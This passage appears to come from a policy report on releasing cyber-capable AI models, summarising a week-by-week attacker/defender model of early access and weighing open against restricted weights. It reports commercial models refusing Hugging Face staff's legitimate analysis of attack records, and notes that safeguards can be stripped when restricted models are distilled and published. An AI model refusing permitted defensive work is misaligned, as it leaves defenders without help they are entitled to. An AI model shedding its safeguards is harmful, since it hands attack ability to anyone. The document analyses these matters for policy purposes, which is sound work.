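Landolt and colleagues model early access as a race over software flaws, played in week-long rounds. To attack, a player has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. Every attempt to find, write or test something succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. Attackers can also study a patch to work out the flaw it repairs.

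If we ignore that shortcut, the team's estimates for Mythos Preview imply that an attacker needs about 7.1 weeks on average to prepare an exploit, and a defender about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 11.7 and 13.2 weeks. Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but increases the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender has Mythos, the defender needs 10.2 weeks and the attacker 11.7, and the defender usually finishes first.

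The company chooses how long to keep the new model from attackers by weighing the damage prevented against a cost for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview and two software flaws, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release. In a test of four model releases, with 150 random sets of abilities drawn for each, early release to defenders was the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

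The success rates behind these results are estimates, not direct measurements. The team gave the language model GPT-5.1 benchmark results and had it play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The random draws cover the differences between the experts' answers but not the mistakes they could easily share because one model played them all. The range of 80% to 95% shows how stable the result is under the team's assumptions, not how likely early access is to be the right policy.

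The team also had to choose a cost of delay, because companies do not publish one. The best head start is shorter when that cost is higher, and it falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is only one flaw. In practice, Anthropic released Fable 5, with its safeguards, less than ten weeks after Mythos Preview.

A more serious problem is that attackers in this race cannot get a better model until the head start ends. Open models' catch-up times on cyber tasks fall in a range whose middle is about 24 weeks (five and a half months), so attackers could have a comparable model before the head start is over. Commey's model allows for this, and in his main example releasing to defenders first is still better, but only narrowly.

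### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a model thoroughly only if they have a copy. Researchers could trace a model's misbehaviour to villains in its training data because they worked with open models. A company can instead let auditors study its weights in private, but then the company chooses the auditors.

Open models also make customers less dependent on a few large companies. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a business can keep using a model after its maker raises the price or withdraws it. Restricting a model protects the developer's income whether or not it protects the public. But companies can also profit from publishing weights, for example by undercutting a competitor, while misuse harms other people.

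Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports the argument that open models help defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM 5.2, an open model, which also kept the records inside the company. The month before, a government order had suddenly cut Anthropic's customers off from a hosted model, which could not have happened with a model they had already downloaded.

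Attackers get the same independence, as the Toronto group showed with its worm. Meserole warned Congress that developers who distil a restricted model and publish the result spread the original's abilities without its safeguards. He has an interest in the matter because he represents companies that mostly sell access to their models, but the experience with removable safeguards supports his warning. Additional users improve security only if they fix flaws, and a small hospital may lack the staff and equipment to do that.

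OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to expand programmes for trusted users and to give hospitals and water companies access through security providers. This would help organisations that cannot run a large model themselves, but they would still need a company's permission.

Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own computers for work that hosted models refuse. Commey points out that such a model does not have to be public. A developer could supply it privately to emergency teams, or give identified teams a less restricted service during an attack. Either arrangement could have helped Hugging Face in July without giving the same abilities to everyone. The private copies would need good protection, because a thief could run one without the developer's controls.
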